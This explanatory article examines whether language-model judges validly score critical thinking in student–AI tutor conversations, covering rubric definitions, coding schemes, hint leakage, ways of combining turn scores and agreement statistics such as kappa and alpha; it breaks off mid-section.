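# Validity of Language-Model Scores for Critical Thinking in Conversations

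## Critical thinking, rubrics and model graders

To score critical thinking with a large language model, someone gives the model the text of a conversation and a description of good reasoning, and the model returns a score for how well a person in the conversation reasoned. This practice builds on the critical thinking tests that psychologists and philosophers have developed for decades, and on the work of education researchers, who have coded transcripts of online class discussions by hand since the 1990s. A model does the coding much faster and for much less money.

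The resulting score is valid if it measures critical thinking, and checking this requires a definition of critical thinking.

### What a judge takes in and returns

Researchers call a language model that scores conversations a judge, and a person who does the same job a rater. The judge receives the transcript, a rubric and instructions. A rubric is a set of written criteria with a description of each score level. For "use of counterarguments", the bottom level might read "mentions no opposing view" and the top level "states a serious opposing view and answers it". The instructions specify which speaker to score and how to format the answer. The judge returns a score and, usually, a rationale, which is a few sentences explaining the score.

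*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes other forms of judge, which may assess texts singly, in pairs or as a list, with or without a reference answer, and may also suggest improvements. It also cites a finding by Hu and colleagues that models often grade by their own version of a criterion and ignore the definition in the prompt. Including a good rubric in the prompt therefore doesn't prove that the judge applied it. The judge's rationale doesn't prove this either, since it is more text from the same model and may not describe how the score was produced.

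Model graders appeal mostly because they save labour. A teacher with a full classroom catches only a fraction of the reasoning behind students' answers, according to EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), and some of that reasoning now happens in chats with an AI tutor that the teacher never sees. Mike Kentz, a teacher interviewed there, grades the chats themselves but caps them at around ten messages to limit the work. Developers of AI tutors have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare six versions of an AI coach for dental hygiene students on 200 test scenarios, which meant grading 1,200 replies on seven criteria each in a field already short of teaching staff.

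A conversation has at least two speakers, so whoever sets up the judge must also decide whose work to score. Kentz scores the learner's reasoning. DeShong and colleagues scored the AI tutor, whose job is to support the learner's reasoning with questions and feedback. Researchers in online education have often scored the exchange as a whole, measuring how far a group got with a problem without identifying who was responsible for the progress.

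A tutor can invite critical thinking, or reason well itself, without the student showing any critical thinking. If a tutor asks a student what evidence would change her mind and she types "idk", the tutor has invited critical thinking but the student hasn't shown any. If the tutor instead lays out a careful argument and the student types "ok makes sense", the transcript contains good reasoning, but all of it is the tutor's. A judge with vague instructions could easily credit the student with it.

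### What critical thinking means

A score's construct is the quality it is supposed to measure. Here the construct is critical thinking or one of its subskills, and people disagree about what it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* entry treats the rival definitions as versions of one basic idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. The definitions differ on which goals count, what makes thinking careful, and which parts of thinking to look at, so a rubric has to specify all three.

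The definition of critical thinking endorsed by the most experts dates from 1990. The American Philosophical Association had asked Peter Facione to find out how experts understood the term, and he ran a Delphi study, in which panellists answer rounds of questions, read one another's anonymised arguments, and revise their answers. Forty-six experts, about half of them philosophers, took part over six rounds. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) defines critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in six skills.

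- Interpretation: working out what a statement, a chart or a question means.
- Analysis: finding the claims in a piece of reasoning and the reasons offered for them.
- Evaluation: judging whether a source is credible and whether the reasons support the claim.
- Inference: drawing conclusions, noticing what evidence is missing, thinking of alternatives.
- Explanation: stating a result and justifying how one reached it.
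- Self-regulation: checking one's own reasoning and correcting it.

More than 95% of the panel considered analysis, evaluation and inference central to critical thinking, and about 87% said the same of the other three skills. One testing specialist objected that interpretation belongs to communication, and that analysis as the panel defined it overlaps with reading. This matters for scoring transcripts because a student who misreads the tutor's question will look like a weak thinker under a rubric with a row for interpretation, but may only be a weak reader.

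The panel split more deeply over dispositions, the habits and attitudes that lead someone to use the skills, such as inquisitiveness, open-mindedness, fairness and willingness to reconsider. The Center for Assessment (2021) notes that a person may be able to judge whether information is true and still not do it. Of the Delphi panellists who expressed an opinion, 61% held that such dispositions are part of what "critical thinking" means, and 30% wanted the term to cover only the skills. The minority considered a sophist, who argues brilliantly for selfish or deceptive ends, to be a critical thinker, though not a good one. However, 83% agreed that good critical thinkers have these dispositions.

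One transcript can show a critical thinking skill, because the student either spots the weak source or doesn't. But it is a poor sample of a disposition, which is a tendency, particularly when the tutor keeps asking "how do you know?" and the student never needs to think of the question. Facione's panel recommended collecting evidence in many situations and by several methods, and scoring a single chat does neither.

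The panel named the skills but deliberately left out the criteria for doing them well. The best-known criteria are Richard Paul and Linda Elder's intellectual standards. The usual list has nine: clarity, accuracy, precision, relevance, depth, breadth, logic, significance and fairness. The Foundation for Critical Thinking's *Criteria Corner* refers to "at least nine". In *The Miniature Guide to Critical Thinking Concepts and Tools*, Paul and Elder (2016) call clarity the "gateway" standard because nobody can check an unclear statement for accuracy or relevance. The short definitions in NC State University's *Intellectual Standards of Critical and Creative Thinking* can be used almost unchanged as rubric rows. Breadth, for example, means recognising insights on more than one side of a question. But several of the standards, especially clarity and precision, are also standards of good writing,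 so a fluent writer will score points on them whatever the quality of the thought.

Pasquinelli, Farina and colleagues (2020) argue in *Defining and educating critical thinking* that the Delphi list is too broad to teach or test. They ask what would set a course covering all of it apart from one in thinking, problem-solving and self-expression in general. They also find parts of the list too vague to act on. For example, being ready to change one's mind is no virtue when the evidence for one's view is solid, and always changing one's mind is no better than never changing it. They define critical thinking as the ability to judge the epistemic quality of information, meaning how far it deserves belief, and to set one's confidence accordingly. This definition is much easier to turn into a test, but it leaves out much of what the Delphi panel included, such as presenting an argument well. Pasquinelli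 and colleagues warn teachers against suggesting that presentation is what counts in a debate.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Two students discuss with an AI tutor whether a sleep supplement works. The only evidence is a survey by the manufacturer, in which nine in ten users reported sleeping better. One student writes, with poor spelling, that the company ran the survey itself, that nobody checked people who took nothing, and that the supplement might work but she wouldn't pay for it yet. The other writes three tidy paragraphs, defines "better sleep", mentions cost and side effects as drawbacks, and concludes that the product certainly works because nine in ten people can't be wrong.

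Three raters scoring these two students for critical thinking would get different results if each used a different definition or rubric. A rater using Pasquinelli's definition would put the first student near the top and the second near the bottom. A rater using the nine standards would find a smaller gap and might rank the second student higher, because the second student gains on clarity, breadth and perhaps depth, and loses mainly on logic. A rater using a rubric with one row for each of the six Delphi skills would give the first student points for evaluation and inference and the second points for interpretation and explanation, so their averages could be nearly equal.

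The same thing happens in real rubrics. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, quote Pasquinelli's definition with approval as one that is specific and feasible to put into practice. Their rubric comes from another source, a skills progression for high schools, and it has six rows:

- synthesising multiple sources
- evaluating the strength of evidence
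- using counterarguments
- relying on facts over opinions
- drawing conclusions
- avoiding logical fallacies

Each of the rubric's six rows has five levels, from "Not Applicable" to "Exemplifying". No row measures whether the writer's confidence fits the evidence, which is half of the definition the paper quotes. The paper also drops the skill of seeking information because it used finished essays, which do not show the writer's search. A conversation might show it, so a rubric carried over from essays can miss evidence of that skill.

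### One general skill, or many

Scholars also disagree, across all these definitions, about whether critical thinking is a single general ability or a set of abilities tied to subjects. Pasquinelli and colleagues summarize the positions. The psychologist Diane Halpern and the philosopher Tim van Gelder treat it as a general skill that a person can learn in one setting and use in another. The psychologist Daniel Willingham holds that it depends heavily on content. He argues that historians and scientists treat facts differently, and that someone who lacks knowledge of a field cannot see the structure of its problems beneath their surface. He advises deciding what counts as critical thinking in each subject and teaching that. John McPeck accepted that the skill is specific but denied that this stops it from transferring.

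In Facione's account, the Delphi panel looked for middle ground, holding that the skills themselves transcend subjects but that using them successfully in some contexts "demands domain-specific knowledge". That may well be right, but it doesn't help much in interpreting a score. If Willingham is right, a high score on a chat about climate data is weak evidence of how the same student would handle a contract or a diet claim, and a low score may only mean that she knew no chemistry. Peczuh and colleagues call the matter an open question and limit themselves to subskills for weighing information and forming opinions. A cautious reader should likewise apply a single-topic score only to the topic it came from.

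### How researchers coded discussions before judges

Researchers were reading transcripts of class discussions for signs of critical thinking long before language models could, and two of their schemes for doing so still influence the field.

Newman, Webb and Cochrane published theirs in 1995. It has forty-odd indicators in ten categories, among them relevance, justification, linking of ideas and critical assessment. Most indicators come in pairs. A coder marks a plus where someone backs up a claim with evidence, for instance, and a minus where someone makes a claim and offers nothing. For each category the coder then works out a critical thinking ratio:

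(pluses − minuses) ÷ (pluses + minuses)

The ratio runs from −1, where every marked passage is uncritical, to +1, where every one is critical. Thirty critical passages and ten uncritical ones give 0.5, as do three critical passages and one uncritical one, so the ratio measures the balance of a discussion but not the amount of thinking in it. Bullen objected in 1998 that the indicators were ambiguous and overlapped, so one remark could fit several.

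The group used this approach to compare seminars held in person with seminars held by computer conference, an early form of online forum. Newman (1996), in *An Experiment in Group Learning Technology*, reported significantly deeper critical thinking in the computer conferences. Newman, Johnson and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating the Quality of Learning in Computer Supported Co-Operative Learning*, found more mixed results, with face-to-face seminars better for exploring problems creatively and producing ideas, and conferences better for linking and interpreting them. Some of the difference may come from the medium. People who type have time to support a claim with a reason they might leave unstated in speech, and the coder can then read it.

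The other scheme is cognitive presence. In *Critical Thinking and Computer Conferencing* (2001), Garrison, Anderson and Archer took from John Dewey the idea that inquiry moves through phases, and sorted messages from online courses by phase. In the triggering event, someone raises a problem. In exploration, participants brainstorm and exchange information. In integration, they connect ideas into a tentative answer, and in resolution they test or defend it. A fifth category holds messages that show no critical thinking. Coders classify each message as a whole. If they can't tell which phase it shows, they choose the earlier one; if it clearly shows several, they choose the latest.

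Two graduate students used the scheme to code three weeks of discussion, which contained 51, 20 and 24 messages. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.49 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Some of that rise was surely real progress, but the team revised the scheme after each of the first two transcripts, and the last figure comes from only 24 messages. The coders agreed on 20 of those messages, eight of which they put in the category for no critical thinking. The main source of disagreement in every round was the distinction between exploring ideas and integrating them. In the final transcript, 42% of messages were exploration, 13% integration and 4% (a single message) resolution.

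Garrison and colleagues stated explicitly that their four-phase scheme describes a group's process, and that the critical thinking an individual has acquired is better judged from individual assignments. A judge that sorts a student's messages into the four phases and reports the result as her critical thinking is using the scheme in a way they advised against.

Breivik (2016), in *Critical Thinking in Online Educational Discussions Measured as Progress through Inquiry Phases*, raises a more basic objection. Nearly every account of critical thinking centers on evaluating claims, which means asking whether the grounds are true and relevant and whether the conclusion follows. Coders of cognitive presence hardly look at this. A group can move from a problem to a defended solution by relying on a false claim that no member questions. The coding guide supports his objection, since it lists "Offers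 unsupported opinions" as a sign of exploration, which counts as a phase of critical inquiry.

### Reliability and validity

Breivik's complaint concerns validity, while the coders' figures concern reliability, meaning how far scores repeat when someone scores the same work again. A program that graded answers by word count, giving five points for more than 300 words, four for more than 200, and so on down, would be perfectly reliable because it would always give the same answer the same score. It might even agree fairly well with teachers, because students who reason carefully often write more. But it would measure length rather than reasoning, so students could gain points by padding and lose them by giving a sharp answer in forty words.

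Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. For example, a score based only on word count shows how long an answer is but provides hardly any evidence that the student thinks critically. Specialists who follow Michael Kane's work on validity arguments insist on considering use, because the same score may be good enough for practice feedback but not for a final grade.

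Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish random errors, which make scores vary from one run to the next and hurt reliability, from systematic errors, which push scores the same way every time and hurt validity. Repeating the measurement will not expose systematic errors, and agreement between judges does not rule them out. DeShong and colleagues found that two judges they ran on their own hardware ranked replies much as two commercial judges did on six of seven criteria. They did not call any of the judges accurate, because models can share a bias and no dental hygiene expert had yet graded the replies. They also cite a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

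Chehbouni and colleagues use a four-level framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier to find where a score goes wrong. The levels are everything people mean by a term such as "critical thinking", the definition a researcher picks, the procedure for scoring, and the scores themselves. The missing row for confidence in Peczuh and colleagues' rubric is an error between the definition and the procedure. When a judge does not apply its rubric, the error is between the procedure and the scores.

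Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach, whose framework Chehbouni and colleagues apply to judges, list seven aspects of it. The examples in the right-hand column apply these aspects to critical thinking.

| Facet | What it asks | Example for a critical-thinking score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A teacher compares the highest- and lowest-scored chats and finds the order sensible |
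| Content | Does the measure cover every relevant part of the construct? | A rubric based on the Delphi definition has a row for each of the six skills |
| Convergent | Do scores go along with other measures of the same construct? | Judge scores rise and fall with those of trained raters |
| Discriminant | Do scores vary with something they should not measure? | Scores follow length, spelling or knowledge of chemistry |
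| Predictive | Do scores predict related things? | High scorers later do better at spotting an unreliable source |
| Hypothesis | Do scores support what is already known about the construct? | Scores go up after a course with a proven effect on reasoning |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Students learn to sprinkle "on the other hand" through their chats |

Early work on judges relied almost entirely on convergent validity, showing that the judge's scores correlated with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this evidence is only as good as the human scores, and that the comparison is often sloppy. They looked at how three papers used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original raters had judged fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, comparing five summaries at a time. The later papers gave their judges other definitions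 of fluency, or scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and had them score summaries singly or in pairs. If researchers can't measure fluency consistently across studies, they will have more trouble with critical thinking.

### The MT-Bench result of 2023

The best-known convergent evidence for model judges dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions of the kind people put to a chatbot. People and judges each compared two chatbots' answers to the same question and said which they preferred. Strong judges, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with the human preference more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. DeShong and colleagues still cite the 80% figure in 2026 as grounds for using judges at all.

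GPT-4's 80% agreement with human choices helped make model judges a normal tool, but it tells us little about how well they score critical thinking. People choosing between two chatbot answers may go by helpfulness, tone, layout or length, and a judge can match their choices by going by the same things. The texts were polished answers from models, whereas a learner's side of a chat is often short, hesitant and misspelt, and the reasoning may sit in one half-finished sentence. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than placing one student on a five-level scale, and with no ties allowed, a coin toss would match the human choice half the time. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and may follow a rubric far better, but the 80% figure can't show that they do, because nobody in that experiment was scoring a learner's reasoning.

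## How a conversation becomes a score

A judge can only score reasoning that a learner has put into words. Someone who agrees with everything in a chat may have weighed each claim carefully or may have stopped reading, and the transcript looks the same either way. The score therefore depends partly on how much reasoning the task and the conversation partner (a person or an AI) lead the learner to express. Designers must then choose how much text to score at once, how to treat messages that show no reasoning, and how to combine many small labels into one number. Each of these choices can change the score even if the learner's thinking stays the same.

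### Getting the learner to show the skill

Test designers have a method for the first step, called evidence-centred design. They write down what they want to be able to claim about a student, work out which behaviour would support the claim, and build a task that gives the student a reason to behave that way. Researchers at ETS, a testing organisation, used to do this for conversations by scripting every path a chat could take, which cost a lot of expert time but made scoring simple. Forsyth, Zapata-Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Conversations*, replaced the script with a prompt to a language model, which they refined more than fifty times. The model could improvise, and the number of possible paths grew so large that scoring became a new problem. (They compared only ten conversations of each kind, with simulated students in the model-led ones.)

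Google's Vantage, described in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), is designed to keep the improvisation while regaining some control. A learner does a task in a chat with several AI teammates, and a single model, the "Executive LLM", writes the lines for all of them. This model is given the scoring rubric and is prompted to create situations in which the learner will show the skill. For conflict resolution, it can make one teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until the learner responds. In one conversation about regulating social media, a participant checked which teammate was on which side. The model, writing as a teammate called Leo, then asked how the group could reach a decision, to test whether the participant would propose a way.

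The study had 188 participants, aged 18 to 25, all native English speakers in the United States. Each held two conversations of about half an hour. The researchers dropped three conversations for technical faults, leaving 373. The task was either to plan an experiment on paper towels or to prepare for a debate on social media. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation to steering toward conflict resolution, steering toward project management, or no steering, with a separate model for each teammate.

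When steering targeted the skill being scored, 92.4% of conversations had enough evidence to score project management and 85% had enough to score conflict resolution, significantly more than without steering. Merely telling participants to pay attention to the skill made no detectable difference. But steering toward one skill reduced the share of turns that showed the other, so a short conversation probably can't cover a long rubric well.

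Both skills are parts of collaboration, and neither percentage measures critical thinking. The percentages also depend on what the AI judge counted as evidence, although Globerson and colleagues report that human ratings gave similar results.

Vantage assesses critical thinking with a "Chief Editor" task, in which the learner plays an editor deciding whether to publish a flawed article. The learner can question the journalist and use an AI research tool. In one article, the journalist cites a study in which heavy coffee drinkers had higher cholesterol and concludes that coffee speeds up heart disease. This is a sensible design because a bad argument gives the learner a reason to object. The rubric has one part for interpreting and analysing and another for evaluating and judging, and each includes a row for how well the learner uses the AI tool. Older definitions of critical thinking don't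 include this skill. A learner who spots the flaw unaided may never need the tool, which would leave nothing to score in those rows.

Steering a conversation can also keep a learner from showing part of the skill being scored. On the conflict resolution rubric, a learner who acknowledges a conflict only when prompted gets 2 out of 4, and one who points out a disagreement before it becomes open gets 4. A teammate who starts an open fight gives the learner a conflict to resolve but no chance to point out the disagreement early. Critical thinking has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because noticing that a claim needs checking is a large part of the skill.

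### When the conversation partner gives the answer away

A conversation partner that prompts too heavily supplies the evidence that should come from the person being tested. Burleigh, Han and DiCerbo (2025), in *Beyond the Hint*, studied this in Khan Academy's maths assessments, where a chatbot asks students to explain their answers. They call a message an inappropriate hint if it reveals a concept that the student is supposed to demonstrate. Suppose a student solves 1.5x = 3 by dividing, and the test is meant to check whether she understands inverse operations. If the chatbot asks "How does dividing undo the multiplication?", it has stated the idea for her. She can now agree or rephrase it, and no judge can tell from her reply whether she knew it before.

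Their remedy was self-critique. The chatbot drafts a message, and a second step checks the draft for hints and replaces it if it finds one. The team first tested this at 179 points in simulated conversations, chosen because the chatbot had given a hint there at least once in ten tries. The share of messages with hints fell from 65.9% to 6.1%, a drop of 90.7%. They then tested it at 350 points in conversations with real students, where the share fell from 27.4% to between 6.9% and 20.9%, a drop of 24% to 75%, depending on which model did the critique.

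The technique looks useful, but the figures need careful interpretation. Burleigh and colleagues picked moments where hints were likely, so 27.4% is not the usual rate. The students never saw the revised messages, so the study can't show that scores became more accurate. GPT-5-mini, the model with the largest drop, also judged the results, and its agreement with human experts on the real conversations was moderate (a kappa of about 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experts found the task hard too. Before discussion, all three agreed on only 53 of the first 120 messages.

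Hints are probably harder to define for critical thinking than for maths. An algebra question has only a few concepts that the model must avoid giving away. In a discussion of evidence, a student who is asked a good question like "could anything else have caused this?" no longer has to come up with the idea of an alternative cause, which may be what the rubric rewards. Language models also readily give help when students ask for it. When a simulated student in the ETS work asked for a hint about volcanoes, the model compared an approaching eruption to a drumroll that gets faster and faster and asked how this might relate to the frequency of earthquakes, which left little to work out.

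One defence is to hide the rubric from the conversation partner. For *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) built a chat exam in which students explain ideas and defend positions. An interviewer model talks to the student without seeing the rubric or the reference answers. A hidden evaluator model has both, tracks the student's progress, and sends the interviewer short guidance such as "ask the student to elaborate".

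Credit also depended on how much help the student needed. A student who gave the relevant point after a general question met the criterion. One who gave it only after a specific question partly met it, and one who just repeated the interviewer got no credit.

Reference answers still leaked when Challen and Zilles tested the system on a simulated student that knew all the material but gave only one fact per question. Under their rules, the student should have earned the second-highest grade at most, but the system gave it the highest. While probing for more, the evaluator had included terms from the reference answers in its guidance to the interviewer, which passed them on to the student. Vantage has no barrier between the scoring criteria and the conversation, since the model that writes the teammates' lines has the whole rubric.

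### Turn, episode or whole conversation

A turn is one message from one speaker. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), a study of students' chats with an AI assistant, coded each student message separately. Its coders could label a message "procedural", so they didn't have to find a view about knowledge in every message. Scoring by turn lets a teacher see which message received which label. Its weakness is that people often spread an argument over several messages, each of which looks weak by itself.

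Other systems score the conversation as a whole. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) describes the Khan Academy assessments, in which human raters and models read the full chat and mark each criterion as met or not met. Reading the full chat helps judges follow arguments spread across the conversation, but they sometimes credit the student with the partner's good reasoning. The coding prompt in *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) is meant to prevent this by instructing the model to count only explicit evidence and to rate the level of thinking in the student's own turns, regardless of what the AI wrote.

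An episode is a run of turns about one question, so it falls between a single turn and a whole conversation. Challen and Zilles divide their exams into episodes. A student might first explain the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and then defend a view on whether current AI models pass it. The evaluator has separate criteria for each part. The episode seems the most natural unit for critical thinking because a claim, the challenge to it and the reply usually belong together, but someone has to decide where each episode begins and ends.

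Vantage scores each turn, but its judge rates each message with the conversation as context. People who rate single messages often choose the same labels as a model. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), they chose the judges' label for 33 of 40 messages. However, AI agents wrote all 40, and agents tend to express themselves more fully than students who give short replies such as "idk maybe".

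### Turns with no evidence

Vantage's judge, a version of Google's Gemini, gives each human turn a level from 1 to 4 on each part of the skill, or returns "NA" if the turn shows no evidence. It does this 20 times per turn. If any of the 20 results is NA, the turn becomes NA. Otherwise the turn gets the most common level.

This is a strict rule. Suppose the judge has some fixed chance p of returning NA each time it reads a particular turn, and the 20 readings are independent. The chance that the turn keeps its score is then

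(1 − p)²⁰

If the chance p that a single run finds no evidence is 1%, the turn is kept 82% of the time. At 10%, it is kept only 12% of the time. Even when the judge finds evidence in 95% of runs, the turn is kept only 36% of the time. The rule protects against scoring turns that contain no evidence, but it will tend to discard short, half-formed remarks, and much of a learner's reasoning may look like that. Taking the most common level also hides disagreement between runs, since eleven 2s and nine 3s give the same result as twenty 2s.

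A no-evidence label is still useful because it can separate a lack of evidence from poor performance. For conflict resolution, a 1 means that the learner ignored a conflict or made it worse, while NA may only mean that everyone got along. Khan Academy's met-or-not-met scoring has no such option. Its conversations end when the student has satisfied every criterion, after four turns, or when the student leaves, so a student who closes the window early gets the same "not met" as one who gives a wrong explanation. That may be acceptable when the chatbot asks every student the key question at the start, but it would be unfair in an open discussion where the question might never come up.

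Raters can also flag insufficient evidence when they score a whole conversation. In *CLARA* (2026), a tool for analysing group discussions, human raters and a model scored seven aspects of collaboration from 0 to 100 and listed the key evidence for each score. They left the evidence field blank when the discussion didn't show enough of that aspect. The comparison of human and model scores covered only ten discussions, but asking for evidence with each score is good practice because it makes unsupported scores easy to spot.

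If empty turns are dropped, a learner who makes one insightful remark and then replies only "ok" for the next twenty minutes might be scored on that remark alone. A conversation score should therefore be reported with the number of turns used to calculate it.

### From turn labels to one score

The simplest ways to combine turn labels are to take the average, the highest or the lowest. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing chatbots, takes the lowest by default, so that one bad turn lowers the score for the whole dialogue. Taking the lowest makes sense for a chatbot that must not fail, but much less sense for a learner, who should be free to try out a weak idea and drop it.

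Globerson and colleagues used human scores to decide how to combine turn labels into a conversation score. Two raters from New York University labelled turns and gave each conversation an overall score or NA. The team then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the raters' overall scores from the judge's turn labels. A second regression predicts whether the raters would give a score at all. The researchers tested the formulas with leave-one-out cross-validation, predicting each conversation with a formula fitted to the others.

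About half the conversations received a human rating, and about half of those received two, so the raters can be compared on roughly ninety conversations. They agreed moderately, with kappas from 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice. These figures cover both the decision to score at all and the scores themselves. The researchers used quadratic weighted kappa for the scores, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The judge agreed with the raters about as much as the raters agreed with each other. Google's announcement, *Towards developing future-ready skills with generative AI* (Elidan and Haramaty, 2026), calls the judge's ratings comparable to those of human experts.

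Because of the regression, that claim is narrower than it sounds. A judge could rank every conversation exactly as a rater does but always score one level lower, giving 1, 2 and 3 where the rater gives 2, 3 and 4. If the three levels are equally common, their quadratic weighted kappa is only 0.57. A regression fitted to the rater's scores would add one level, raising the kappa to 1. The human raters had practice and discussion, which also bring people's scores closer together, but no formula adjusted one rater's scores to match the other's.

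In leave-one-out testing, the formula is fitted to every conversation except the one whose score it has to predict, so its predictions can still reflect how strict these two raters are and what they reward. Most participants held two conversations, so unless the researchers held out both together, the formula could also have been fitted to one of a person's conversations and tested on the other. The result supports the claim that the system can stand in for these raters on these tasks when there are some human ratings to fit the formula to. It doesn't show how well the system would do with new raters, a new task or no human ratings, and a school that adopted the tool would face all three.

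There is no comparison with human ratings yet for critical thinking. Globerson and colleagues said in their April 2026 paper that they were still collecting those ratings, and Google does not appear to have released any since. In their study, Gemini played the learner, and steered conversations gave more evidence than unsteered ones on both parts of the rubric. They also used a different no-evidence rule for this skill. The model gave the lowest and highest plausible scores for each conversation, and the result was NA unless the two matched, so NA could mean that more than one score was plausible. Elidan and Haramaty describe Vantage as offering "validated assessment" and list critical thinking among its skills, but the validation with people's conversations covers only two collaboration skills.

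Simulated learners can help find faults in a test, but they are weak evidence that it works on people. In the collaboration study, the researchers told Gemini to act at a given skill level, and steering helped the judge recover that level. But the simulated learner was following the same rubric that the steering model and the judge used. A real student has never seen the rubric and may show good judgment in a way it doesn't describe.

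### Six messages, several scores

In an invented example, a student called Maya discusses school start times with an AI tutor, and the judge scores how well she evaluates evidence. She gets level 1 if she accepts the evidence without question, level 2 if she doubts it without saying why, level 3 if she names a specific flaw, and level 4 if she also says what evidence would settle the matter.

The tutor opens by telling Maya that a nearby school moved its start time to 9:30 and its grades went up, and asks whether this shows that later starts work. Maya says yes, because the grades rose right after the change. The tutor asks whether anything else changed at that school that year. Maya writes, "they got two new maths teachers". The tutor asks what she would tell the school board. Maya replies that the new teachers could explain the rise, and that she'd want to see a school that changed only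 its start time before saying later starts work.

Suppose a judge follows Vantage's rule for single turns. Maya's first message gets a 1. In nineteen of twenty readings of her second message, the judge counts the new teachers as a rival explanation and gives a 3. In the other reading, it counts them only as a fact about staffing and returns NA, so the turn becomes NA. Her last message gets a 4. The conversation's score then depends on how the two scores and the NA are combined.

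| How the score is made | Maya's score |
|---|---|
| Lowest scored turn | 1 |
| Average, counting the blank turn as zero | 1.7 |
| Average of the scored turns | 2.5 |
| Average, if a majority of readings decides the second message | 2.7 |
| Whole conversation, with less credit for prompted ideas | 3 |
| Whole conversation, with full credit for where she ends up | 4 |

With a regression, Maya would get a 3 if the human raters usually gave about half a level more than the average of the scored turns.

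Counting the blank as zero is a mistake because it treats missing evidence as bad reasoning. The other scores measure different things. If a teacher wants to know whether Maya questions evidence unprompted, her first message is the best guide, and it is poor. If the teacher wants to know whether she can find and use a flaw once someone points her toward it, she deserves a 3 or a 4. Taking the lowest turn seems hard to defend here because it punishes her for changing her mind, and correcting one's own reasoning is one of the six skills on the Delphi list.

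In the second question, the tutor tells Maya to look for another change at the school. Some evidence is lost whichever rule the judge uses, because nobody can know whether she would have thought to look for one herself. Asking "How sure are you, and why?" would have left that step to her. But she did come up with the comparison to a school that changed only its start time.

Challen and Zilles found a similar gap with real students. Their evaluator updated its grades after every message. Students in a small university course completed 41 attempts, 40 of which received a grade. After the course, a different model graded the finished transcripts from scratch. It matched the original grade in only 35% of cases and was usually harsher. The original system had given the top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts, and the new model gave it to 2. When the original model regraded the finished transcripts,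 it also matched its own earlier grades only about a third of the time. The two sets of whole-transcript grades agreed in 65% of cases. Most of the difference therefore came from grading during the conversation, which had given too much credit for points that the interviewer had drawn out with detailed questions.

The whole-transcript grades aren't necessarily right. When Challen and Zilles graded ten of the transcripts themselves, they agreed on six, partly because they differed over how much credit a prompted answer deserves. They now plan to use the running grades only to steer the conversation and to take the official grade from a second reading of the finished transcript. When the two grades differ, they plan to send the attempt to the instructor.

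## How repeatability and agreement are measured

Challen and Zilles's six matching grades out of ten could be good or poor agreement, depending on how many would have matched by chance and how far apart the grades were on the other four. Several statistics account for these factors differently, so a judge that looks excellent by one can look useless by another.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement two graders reach with the agreement they would get by chance:

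κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of conversations to which both raters give the same score. Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to match if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose raters call 80 of 100 conversations adequate and 20 strong. A judge that calls every conversation adequate agrees with them 80% of the time. Chance agreement is also 80% (0.8 × 1 for "adequate" plus 0.2 × 0 for "strong"), so kappa is 0, which seems right because the judge doesn't distinguish between any of the conversations.

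Kappa ignores the size of a disagreement. On a five-level scale, a 4 against a 5 costs as much as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa fixes this by squaring the gap between the two scores:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed) ÷ (average squared gap expected by chance)

Weighted kappa is κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ, where Oᵢⱼ is the observed share of cases scored i by one grader and j by the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Because the differences are squared, near misses lower kappa much less than large ones do. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' score exactly on a five-level scale only 66.7% of the time, but it was within one level 98.5% of the time, and its weighted kappa was 0.84. If a pass mark falls between two neighbouring levels, the 0.84 is a poor guide to how many people would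 land on the wrong side of it.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the graders' scores together. Alpha handles more than two graders, missing scores, and different ways of measuring the gap between scores. But it gives one number for the whole group, so one unusual grader can produce the same alpha as general disagreement among the graders.

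Alpha and kappa can both be low even when graders rarely differ by much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored legal reasoning from 1 to 5 and were within a point of each other 87% to 91% of the time, but their alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.09. If most scores fall in a narrow range, almost any two will be within a point of each other by chance, and agreement expected by chance doesn't raise alpha or kappa.

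### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = covariance of x and y ÷ (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

Correlation doesn't measure how harsh a grader is or how much of the scale the grader uses. If a judge always scores one point higher than a rater, their scores have a correlation of 1 but never match.

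The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between conversations. For a single rater it is

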